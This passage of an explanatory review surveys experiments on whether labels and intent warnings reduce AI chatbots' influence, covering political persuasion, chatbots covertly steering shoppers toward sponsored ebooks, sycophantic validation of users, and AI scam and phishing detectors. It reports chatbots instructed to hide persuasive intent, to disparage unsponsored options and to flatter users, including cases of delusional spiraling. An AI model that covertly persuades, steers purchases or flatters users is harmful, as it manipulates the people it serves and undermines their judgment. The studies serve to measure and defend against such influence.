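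The 2026 study tested the same idea by slowing the AI down. Its human opponents included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI beat them by 4.6 points, and by 4.1 points after 43 of them had practiced against it. The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its lead over the debaters who had practiced disappeared. Because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, we can't tell which of them mattered, but the result fits the earlier evidence about facts.

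A chatbot's claims don't have to be true to persuade people. Fact-checking software rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate, but the share was lower for some of the most persuasive chatbots. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was told to use other strategies. The errors were probably a byproduct of making so many claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. In the 2026 study, the share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no relationship with whether people felt that the partner had lied.

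A warning that only advised people to watch out for false claims would therefore depend on their ability to spot them, which is poor. It would also not cover persuasion that relies on true but one-sided claims.

### Why knowing the motive might help

In psychology, a forewarning is a warning that an attempt at persuasion is coming. The persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994, explains why one might work. People learn over their lives how persuaders operate. When they recognize that someone is trying to persuade them, they use this knowledge to judge the message, look for what it leaves out and think of arguments against it (counterarguing).

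It is sensible to give a message less weight when its source is an advocate, even if every fact in it is true. Suppose 20 studies have examined a policy, and 10 favor it. If a neutral source picks five studies at random, the chance that all five favor the policy is less than 2%, so someone who hears five favorable results from that source can reasonably conclude that most of the evidence is on that side. But an advocate can always choose five from the 10 favorable studies, so the listener learns only that at least five exist, which is weak evidence about the other 15.

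People sometimes resist pressure because they dislike being pushed, so a warning could also work by leading them to reject the message out of irritation, whatever its quality.

Wood and Quinn reviewed the older experiments on forewarning in two meta-analyses in 2003. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, cite them to support the idea that recognizing a persuader's intent creates resistance. The meta-analyses are a reason to expect warnings about chatbots to have some effect, but they can't establish its size because they long predate chatbots that answer each objection within a second.

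The theory also predicts that a warning will fail if people learn nothing new from it about the motive behind a message. Research on sponsored posts suggests that a disclosure changes how people respond when they learn something new about the motive, and adds little when the motive is already obvious. People learn nothing about motive from a label that only identifies the speaker as an AI.

### Labels that only identify the AI

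*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels that told readers who had written a message. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers chose issues on which few people had firm views, so that the messages could change opinions more easily. At random, the researchers told readers that the author was an expert AI model, told them that it was a human policy expert, or told them nothing about the author.

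The messages moved support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. In the group that saw the AI label, 94.6% believed the label, but support rose by almost the same amount as in the group that saw no label (estimated difference 0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Older participants, however, were less persuaded by a message with the AI label than by one with the human label.

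Boissin and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in conversations. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an AI argued against the unfounded beliefs of 955 people. It was about as persuasive when people thought it was a human expert as when they thought it was an AI.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an identity label and an intent warning in the same experiment. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot. The researchers chose issues from the 2025 British experiments on which AI had been especially persuasive. The chatbot used the most effective prompt from those experiments, which told it to argue with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

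The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One saw an ordinary chat window. Another first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that the chatbot was not a person, and then a banner with the same message throughout the chat. The third saw the same card with an added notice that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion in favor of a named position and not to admit this. The card also quoted part of those instructions. People in the last two groups had to stay on the card for at least 10 seconds. The chatbot received no information about which group a person was in.

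| What people saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position | People who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| Identity label | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| Identity label, intent and instructions | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

The intent warning cut the shift in half. After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the warning reduced it by 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.4 to 9.2. The experiment had no group that discussed a neutral topic, so the 12.6-point shift may include a little movement that the chatbot didn't cause, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the groups.

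Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to show that the identity label had little effect. An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference because a study is too small. In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance on the largest effect they would consider negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. In this study, the limit was 3.7 points in either direction. The adjusted estimate was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. The whole interval is within the limit, so the effect counted as negligible.

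The limit of 3.7 points was generous. It is 29% of the shift in the group without a label, so a label that reduced persuasion by a quarter could have counted as making no practical difference. But the data rule out, with reasonable confidence, a reduction of more than about 2 points, or 16%.

Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But 98% of those who saw no label also knew they had been talking to an AI, and almost a third of them wrongly remembered seeing a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's main explanation for the label's failure is that people already knew they were talking to an AI.

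That explanation doesn't fit the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. Without a label, only 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest weren't sure. The label therefore gave most readers new information, and they believed it, but it still made no difference. Its wording may have made readers trust the message more, because it described the model as an expert. A simpler reading of both experiments is that people don't consider an argument weaker because an AI made it. They may well think of the AI as a neutral source, so learning that it wrote a message wouldn't make them suspect that the message left anything out.

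The intent warning seems to have worked as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. People who saw it were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and reported more counterarguing. They were also about twice as likely to disagree openly in the chat, which is better evidence than their questionnaire answers because it records what they did. They were not significantly angrier, so irritation probably explains little of the effect. Still, the researchers asked about counterarguing only after people had given their final opinion, so some may have reported arguing back because they knew they hadn't changed their minds.

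The warning combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The line saying the chatbot had been told to hide its purpose may have been especially damaging, because it suggests dishonesty as well as advocacy. If a campaign hadn't given its chatbot that instruction, the warning would not include that line and might have less effect.

### A general warning

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that anyone could show without knowing a particular chatbot's purpose. It said that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

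In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. Those who saw the warning were 1.8 points less persuaded on a 100-point scale. The scale averaged four attitude questions and a choice of which of two organizations should receive $100. In the second experiment, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some saw only the general warning, and others also learned which side the AI was instructed to argue.

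| Experiment | Warning | Reduction in persuasion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing policy | General | 1.8 points | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| Fifteen political questions | General | 3.2 points | −0.04 to 6.5 |
| Fifteen political questions | General, plus the AI's side | 3.5 points | 0.1 to 6.9 |

In the second experiment, the result for the general warning narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the result for the specific warning narrowly met it (p = 0.046). This experiment would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the first, which was more precise.

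Orchinik and Rand combined the two experiments and found that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, and that the average reduction was 2.1 points. People who saw no warning moved 8.4 points on average, and 48% of that would be 4 points, not 2.1. The figures differ because each is a weighted average over topics on which people moved by very different amounts, and the percentages give more weight to topics with large shifts. On the housing questions, for example, a cut of 1.8 points would amount to 48% if people without a warning had moved by only 3.8. The average in points is the better measure of how much opinion change a warning prevents, and it is small.

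Another weakness is that the percentage could be too low, because some of the measured change may not be persuasion. The AI usually argued against the person's existing view, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. Suppose people without a warning move 8 points, but would have moved 2 of those anyway. A warning that removes 4 points then cuts persuasion by two thirds, but the measured change by only half.

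Telling people which side the AI would argue made no significant difference beyond the general warning. If that holds up, it matters a great deal in practice, because a general warning can be given without the persuader's cooperation. But the comparison was imprecise. Judging by the reported statistics, it could have missed a difference of around 3 points, which is as large as the effect of the general warning itself. People can also usually work out which side a one-sided chatbot is on within a message or two, so learning this in advance may add little to the warning that it has a side.

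### Do people resist good arguments too?

A useful warning would make bad arguments less persuasive without making good ones much less persuasive. Neither experiment on intent warnings compared the warnings' effects on good and bad arguments.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results are concerning because the intent warning halved the effect of mostly accurate information. They rated 95.7% of their chatbot's claims as accurate, using the fact-checking method from the 2025 British experiments. Participants may have reasonably discounted one-sided evidence, as in the example of the 20 studies, or the warning may have made them more doubtful in general, as the scam tips in Kenya seemed to do.

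DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested a different warning on 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among academic economists on a question such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view, with instructions not to make up evidence. People who had first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the other political party changed their minds 23% less than people who had read nothing. Adding details about the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, raised the reduction to 28%.

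A true but unflattering statement about a chatbot can therefore keep people from correcting a mistaken belief. These warnings appealed to party loyalty, unlike Orchinik and Rand's, and slightly lowered people's trust in AI chatbots in general. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in generative AI, which suggests that their warning was more narrowly targeted. But people whose general trust in AI has not fallen can still dismiss a good argument from it.

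DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a nonpartisan warning that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. It reduced persuasion significantly less than the partisan versions did. The general warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was also nonpartisan, but it mentioned that someone may have told the AI to persuade. The studies differ in topic and design, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that people respond more to a warning about motive than to a reminder that AI makes mistakes.

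To test directly whether warnings help people judge arguments, researchers could use two chatbots, one making a well-supported case and the other a misleading one, and warn half of the people who talk to each. If each chatbot moved people 12 points without a warning and 6 points with one, the warning would have made people harder to persuade without improving their judgment. If the warning instead reduced the shift to 10 points for the well-supported case and 2 for the misleading one, it would have helped them judge. Researchers would struggle to agree on which case was well supported on many political questions, so the test would work best on questions with a factual answer.

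### From a paid study to everyday use

Each person in these experiments saw a warning once, and every warning was correct because the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Outside the laboratory, a general warning would also appear before millions of conversations about recipes or spreadsheets in which the AI had no political aim. People would probably stop reading it, as the students in the app-store experiment increasingly did with permission screens. Showing the warning only when a conversation turned to politics would avoid most of this problem, but would require software that can detect political conversations.

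The participants were also being paid to talk. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, and only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached one of their cards left before the chat began. A voter who receives an unexpected message from a campaign's chatbot can close it. A warning might help most at that point, by leading people to leave before they hear any arguments, but the experiment could not measure that. On the other hand, the people most willing to talk may be the easiest to persuade. A referee raised this concern in the published reviews of Lin and colleagues' *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, and also pointed out that the study had not measured real behavior such as turnout or donations.

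Neither experiment on intent warnings checked whether the protection lasted. If warned and unwarned people lose the same proportion of their shift over time, the gap between them will shrink too. The initial shifts were 12.6 points without a warning and 6.3 with one. If about 40% of each shift remained after a month, the gap would be 2.5 points. If only 14% remained, as in the 2026 follow-up, the gap would be less than 1 point. The gap could also grow if people who had learned to look for one-sidedness applied the lesson to the next chatbot, but they might forget it within weeks, as employees seem to do with phishing training.

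In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the persuader told the truth about itself, which is the biggest difference from everyday use. Real campaigns have a reason to hide their aims. The intent warning halved the chatbot's effect, and people who saw it also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties for the campaign. A campaign that disclosed its aims would therefore lose influence and face more disapproval, while a rival or foreign influence operation that hid them would avoid both.

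### What European law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. It does not require them to warn users that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. Judging by these experiments, a campaign's chatbot could comply fully and lose almost none of its influence.

The evidence that identity labels protect people against political persuasion is poor, but the rule can still be useful because people may have other reasons for wanting to know whether they are talking to a machine. Without a label, most readers in the American experiment could not tell that an AI had written the message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that their results don't cover AI-generated posts in social media feeds, where people may have no idea who or what produced them.

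Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from another EU law, Regulation 2024/900, which covers political advertising but not chatbots. It requires each advertisement to carry a notice saying that it is political and naming its sponsor. If the sponsor used personal data to choose who would see the advertisement, the notice must also explain how. For chatbots, disclosing the sponsor and the aim is probably more useful than disclosing the targeting, because personal targeting added little to AI persuasion in the British experiments.

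This kind of disclosure rule would depend on what campaigns reported, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that it should be binding and open to audit. Auditors could compare a registered campaign's notice with the instructions it gave its chatbot, but they could not do this for an operation that never registered. A general warning has the advantage in that case, because a messaging app could show it before a political conversation without knowing who ran the chatbot.

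## Warnings about AI that sells products or flatters its user

Intent warnings halved the influence of chatbots that argued for a policy. They have done much less against chatbots that steer shoppers toward sponsored products or tell users that they are right. In the largest experiment on each of these last two kinds, the warning changed what people noticed or thought about the AI, but had no clear effect on what they bought or how they judged themselves.

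### Steering readers toward sponsored books

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, they were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year (*Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). A chatbot can do more for an advertiser than a banner ad can, because it both answers the customer's question and chooses how to describe each product.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how far this could shift real choices. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to pick one from a catalog of 5,495, and told them they would receive it. Because of logistical problems, the researchers later paid people the price of the book instead. Some people used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading AI models and showed them five books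 at a time.

The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so someone who ignored sponsorship would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. Because the marking was random, the sponsored books suited the reader no better, on average, than the rest.

The search page and one version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first. Three other versions of the chatbot had instructions to actively promote them. One of these came with a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and "Sponsored" labels on the books. Another had instructions to hide that it was promoting them. After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favored. Their accuracy score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

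| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

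The rate for the search page did not differ significantly from chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by 34 percentage points compared with having it only list sponsored books first. The effect was similar for all five AI models.

The warning and labels reduced those 34 points by 5.7, about a sixth. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so the drop was not statistically significant, though the labels may have helped. But even a reduction of 15.2 points would be only 44% of the persuasion effect, so this warning probably did not work as well as the political ones. The comparison is flawed because the researchers tested the labeled chatbot two weeks after the unlabeled one instead of assigning people to both at the same time. They recruited both groups in the same way, so this probably made little difference.

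The chatbots' tactics may help explain why labels had so little effect. They praised nearly every sponsored book, but added caveats to the other four or described them in a few flat words. These caveats and flat descriptions were the best predictors of whether someone chose the sponsored book, though this is only a correlation because the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation. A "Sponsored" label gives readers a reason to discount the praise for one book, but no reason to suspect that the other four may be better than they sound. The chatbots also occasionally presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality.

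### Would people rather have a dollar?

Salvi and colleagues tested whether the chatbot had talked people into books they didn't really want. After the shopping task, they offered each person $1 in place of the chosen book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. If people had merely given in to pressure from a persuading chatbot, they should have taken the dollar more often than the others.

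The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and made the offer again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuading chatbot, compared with 1 point in the search group. The drop was just as large among people who had already seen the sponsorship labels, which suggests that many of them had not connected the label with the advice they were getting.

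Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, but most people may not have cared much which book they got. The average book in the catalog cost $7.40, yet about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar. When the researchers offered $2 in a pilot, nearly everyone took it. By Herley's reasoning about security advice, a shopper with so little to lose has no good reason to work at resisting a recommendation, even after a clear warning. The labels might have more effect on someone choosing a mortgage, but the experiment covered only ebooks.

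### Noticing and resisting

The labels raised the share of people who noticed bias by 17.6 points but lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 points. Even if the whole drop came from people who noticed bias because of the labels, about two thirds of those people chose the same kind of book they would have chosen without the labels. More than 39.9% of people may have understood the labels, because some may not consider an openly declared promotion "bias".

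Hiding its intent made the chatbot much less persuasive than the one that promoted sponsored books openly. It described the unsponsored books more fully and linked the sponsored ones to the reader's tastes less often. Compared with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, the openly persuasive chatbot led 34 more shoppers per 100 to choose a sponsored book and 12 more to notice bias. The chatbot that hid its intent led 14 more per 100 to choose a sponsored book and 4 more to notice bias.

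A company that worries about being caught therefore has to settle for less than half of the influence. This makes alert customers some deterrent, as long as getting caught hurts the company, which it may well do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with a chatbot that argued politics, people in the persuasion group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

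The hidden version still raised the share of customers choosing sponsored books from 27% to 41%, and more than four in five of its users noticed nothing. A defense that relies on customers noticing would therefore barely reduce this influence. A better AI persuader might also lose less influence by hiding its persuasion.

Outside auditors can detect covert selling much more easily than customers can because they can compare thousands of conversations. Even when the chatbot was hiding its intent, its descriptions of sponsored books averaged 29 words longer than those of other books. Nobody would notice that in a single chat, but it would be obvious in a large sample. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* makes a similar point about politics, that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot says, where outsiders can find it.

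Customers can also protect themselves without noticing that an AI is steering them. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve AI models. This makes sense if much of the steering comes from describing products unevenly, since a table pushes the model to give the same facts about each one. The test measured what models recommended rather than what people bought, and the request helps only customers who remember to make it.

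### Warning people that a chatbot flatters them

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with and validate users even when the users are wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

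Several of the same researchers then tested whether a warning would help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. They randomly assigned each person to see either no label or one of three banners that stayed above the chat throughout. One banner said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. Another said that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

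The identity label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table gives the effects of the two flattery warnings in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 is small, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The last two rows include 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
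| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to make amends | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Only the effects in the first three rows were statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people perceive an AI and how much it influences them, and worry that warnings could give a false sense of protection.

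That description fits the results for making amends better than the results for feeling in the right. Both warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09, nearly as much as the 0.11 by which they lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity. One effect just reached statistical significance and the other just missed it, which is poor evidence that they differ. The researchers had decided in advance that an improvement of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. Of the four intervals in the last two rows, only the one for making amends with the longer warning excludes an improvement of that size. The warnings may therefore have had a small benefit that the experiment could not confirm.

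A large benefit is unlikely. The intent warning in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political experiment reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations, which is larger than even the most favorable end of any interval here. But we can't say what share of the flattery's influence the warnings removed, because every group talked to a flattering chatbot and none talked to a neutral one for comparison.

The last two outcomes are self-reports, although the researchers classify them as behavioral. People rated how right they had been and whether they should apologize, but nobody checked whether they apologized.

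### Other warnings and lessons

In most other recent studies, people became more aware of an AI's faults but did not make clearly better decisions. Several of these studies are small or indirect, so they add less evidence than you might expect from their number.

The study closest to this topic is a 2026 experiment by Marvel and Ju on flattering AI in political discussions. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, it found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that flattery produced. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, in which a short lesson about AI did not stop people from relying on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

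A lesson could do more than a label, because it can teach people to ask questions that draw less flattery. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* with 60 people who had little experience with chatbots. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in imagined survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and gave a final answer. Halfway through the experiment, everyone watched a short video about AI and its tendency to flatter. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to leave personal assumptions out of their questions, request criticism and ask for evidence.

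After the special lesson, the AI was much less likely to put a user's wrong item in exactly the same place on its own list. But it repeated just as many of the wrong items overall, and people's final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. The other group had also heard about flattery, which made any benefit of the lesson harder to detect, and 60 people are too few to rule out a moderate one. The study suggests that some apparent flattery is the model reusing what the user typed, which skepticism alone won't prevent.

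Warnings can also be set to appear only when a system detects a problem. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that sends each chatbot reply to a second AI model, usually from a different company, and flags problems such as flattery or overconfidence. In a two-week trial with 45 frequent users, nearly all said they had become more aware of potential harms, but their behavior didn't necessarily change visibly. With so few participants, only a large change would have been easy to see. One participant reported putting less emotion into prompts after seeing how often the replies were flattering.

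Repeated disclaimers could backfire. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may take "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign that the AI is honest, and so trust it more. This didn't happen in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, where the warning named a specific fault and trust fell.

### Why knowing about flattery may not be enough

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test whether a chatbot could mislead a perfectly rational user who knew it might flatter her. "Delusional spiraling" means becoming very confident in an outlandish belief over many conversations.

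Suppose a vaccine is safe, but a user thinks there is a 50% chance that it is dangerous and mentions her worry to a chatbot. The chatbot has two true facts about the vaccine. Each has a 40% chance of supporting her worry if the vaccine is safe, and a 60% chance if it is dangerous. A flattering chatbot mentions a fact that supports her worry whenever it has one. The chance that it has at least one is 64% if the vaccine is safe and 84% if it is dangerous.

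If she thinks the chatbot picks facts at random, hearing such a fact raises her estimate of the danger from 50% to 60%. If she knows that it always looks for facts that agree with her, her estimate should still rise, but only to 84/(84 + 64), or about 57%. She then returns more worried, and the chatbot supports her worry again.

In the simulations, informed users spiraled less often than uninformed ones, but some still did. The remaining risk is small for an ideal user, who starts at 50% confidence and reasons perfectly from an accurate picture of the chatbot. Such a user will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred. Uninformed users of a chatbot that always flattered and could invent facts became that sure of a falsehood half of the time. If real people who are warned do much worse than the ideal user, something other than this remaining risk must explain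 the difference.

Case reports suggest that suspecting a chatbot of flattery does not always protect its user. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery. Both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but still sank deeper into their beliefs. In other research they cite, some people who noticed the flattery became more skeptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

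### Why intent warnings did better in politics

Some people must have learned something new from the warnings. In the shopping experiment, only 22% of people noticed that the chatbot was biased when they saw no warning, and the warning nearly doubled that share. The flattery warnings also changed how objective the chatbot seemed. These results count against one possible explanation, that warnings add nothing because people already know that shopping assistants sell things and that chatbots are agreeable.

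People may also need to know an opposing view for a warning to help them. Someone who learns that a chatbot is arguing for a tax cut has probably heard arguments against tax cuts and can recall them. A shopper who has never heard of any of the five books has no other information to compare with the chatbot's descriptions, and someone describing a quarrel may know little about how the other person saw it. If this were the main reason, political warnings should work best on people who already disagreed with the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the effect of their warning depended on people's initial support for the policy. That is only a partial test, because even supporters have usually heard the case against a policy. A better test would be to give half of the shoppers a neutral description of every book, or half of the people in a conflict the other person's account,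 and see whether a warning then worked.

Flattery may also work through feelings that a warning doesn't change. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warnings made people trust the chatbot less but didn't make them feel any less understood, validated or cared for. They cite an earlier study in which human flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere. Marvel and Ju's result also supports this explanation. Their warnings failed even though the topic was politics, which suggests that the kind of influence matters more than the subject. But no experiment has changed how validated people felt while keeping everything else the same. And unless readers enjoyed being told that a book was perfect for them, feelings can't easily explain the shopping results.

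The difference could also come partly from what the researchers measured. People in the political experiments rated their agreement on a scale, which can show small changes of opinion. A warning could make a shopper slightly less keen on a sponsored book without changing which book she picks. People warned that a chatbot will try to persuade them may also understate how much their opinion changed because they don't want to seem gullible, which would make political warnings look more effective than they are. Orchinik and Rand's donation question doesn't resolve this, because they averaged it with attitude questions. Nobody has yet tested the same warning on opinions, purchases and personal conflicts in one experiment.

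People's trust in an AI is a poor guide to how much it influences them. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced persuasion without significantly lowering trust in generative AI, while the flattery warnings lowered trust in the chatbot but did not clearly reduce its influence.

### State laws on chatbot labels

US states have begun to treat labels as a way to protect people, especially children, from chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, which would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

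Many proposals rely on reminding users that the chatbot isn't human, but the evidence that this works is weak. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a permanent banner with that message changed neither people's opinion of the chatbot nor its influence on them. MSUToday (2026) quotes researchers who say that people with strong attachments to chatbots already know they are talking to a machine. The same researchers argue that reminders could make isolated people more distressed, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. They made this argument in an opinion paper, and it would need testing before legislators gave up on reminders.

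The laws are also meant to prevent harms that researchers can't measure in a single conversation, such as a teenager's growing dependence on an AI companion over several months. A warning about flattery might do more to limit such dependence than to change how a user responds to any one piece of advice, since adults who saw such a warning said they were less likely to use the chatbot again.

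## AI tools that detect scams, falsehoods and manipulation and warn the user

In the experiments on chatbot warnings, the researchers knew exactly what to warn people about because they had written the chatbot's instructions. Outside a laboratory, someone has to detect the deception first, and AI increasingly does this. Some AI tools only flag a threat, such as a phone call that resembles a scam, while others also explain what looks suspicious. A fact-checking chatbot assesses a claim for the person using it, and AI-written Community Notes do much the same for everyone who sees a post. The most ambitious tools argue with people who already believe something false.

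These designs differ in how much the user has to rely on the AI. Someone who heeds a scam alert can call the bank to check it, but someone who gives up a belief after talking to a chatbot has usually taken the chatbot's evidence on trust.

### Scam alerts on the phone

Google's Scam Detection uses AI to look for signs of fraud in calls and text messages on Android phones. The version for text messages works in more than 20 countries, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. The version for calls works on some Pixel phones in 15 markets and on some Samsung phones in four countries (Sharma, 2026, *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*). Users can also opt in to a stricter mode for text messages that analyzes suspected scams in the cloud and warns about links from unfamiliar numbers (Simons, 2026, *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*).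 People who opt in are probably more careful than average, so the mode may not reach the people who need it most.

Another Android warning is designed for the kind of scam Mr W fell for, in which the caller had persuaded him to install a screen-sharing app. It appears when someone opens a participating banking app while sharing their screen on a call with a number that isn't in their contacts. The user can end the call and stop sharing with one tap, but must wait 30 seconds to continue. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes the pause as a way to break the "spell" of the scammer's pressure.

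The phone checks only whether three conditions are met at the same time, which should be rare in honest calls, so it can show this warning without analyzing the conversation. But a scammer who knows the rule could tell the victim to save the scammer's number first, or to open the bank's app on another device.

Google first tested the warning in the UK in 2025 with Monzo, NatWest and Revolut, and promised in *Android Security* to assess the results before a wider launch. It has since extended the warning to most major UK banks and begun pilots in Brazil, India and the United States. Google says the warning helped "thousands" of people in the UK end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. This figure only counts people who hung up, and Google gives no comparison group and doesn't say how many people saw the warning. Some of those who hung up may have paid when the scammer called back.

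Google's other figures have the same problem. Its detector for callers who impersonate someone in the user's contacts flagged more than a million suspected fake calls in about six months, but the figure doesn't show how many were fake or what people did next. In a survey that Google commissioned, Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report receiving no scam texts in the past week. The survey measured reported exposure to scams rather than responses to warnings, and the two groups may differ in many ways besides their phones.

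A randomized trial of phone warnings would be easier to run than one in a bank, because the phone can record whether the call ended and the bank can record whether money left the account. Google could show some users the full warning and others only the 30-second pause, to test whether the warning's text has any effect beyond that of the delay.

### Explaining why a page looks like phishing

In *Explain, Don't Just Warn!*, Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh (2025) tested whether a better explanation helps people recognize phishing pages that the browser misses. Their tool, PhishXplain, runs after the browser has flagged a page. A small language model on the user's computer compares the page's code with a list of 26 common signs of phishing, such as an odd web address or a request for unnecessary personal details. It then fills in a prepared sentence about each sign it finds. The user sees up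 to four of these explanations beside a screenshot with the suspicious parts outlined.

In a month of testing on live phishing sites, the tool produced explanations for 94% of the 7,091 sites that Google's Safe Browsing flagged. The researchers checked a sample of 1,368 explanations and judged 96% of them correct. The tool typically took about five seconds to generate a warning.

For the experiment, 150 Americans each looked at four phishing pages. Half saw PhishXplain's warnings and half saw Google's standard one, and everyone wrote down why they thought each page was phishing. They then judged eight new pages that had no warnings. Averaging the results for the individual pages gives these rates:

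| | Explained warnings | Standard warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages recognized | 87% | 60% |
| Genuine pages recognized | 74% | 65% |

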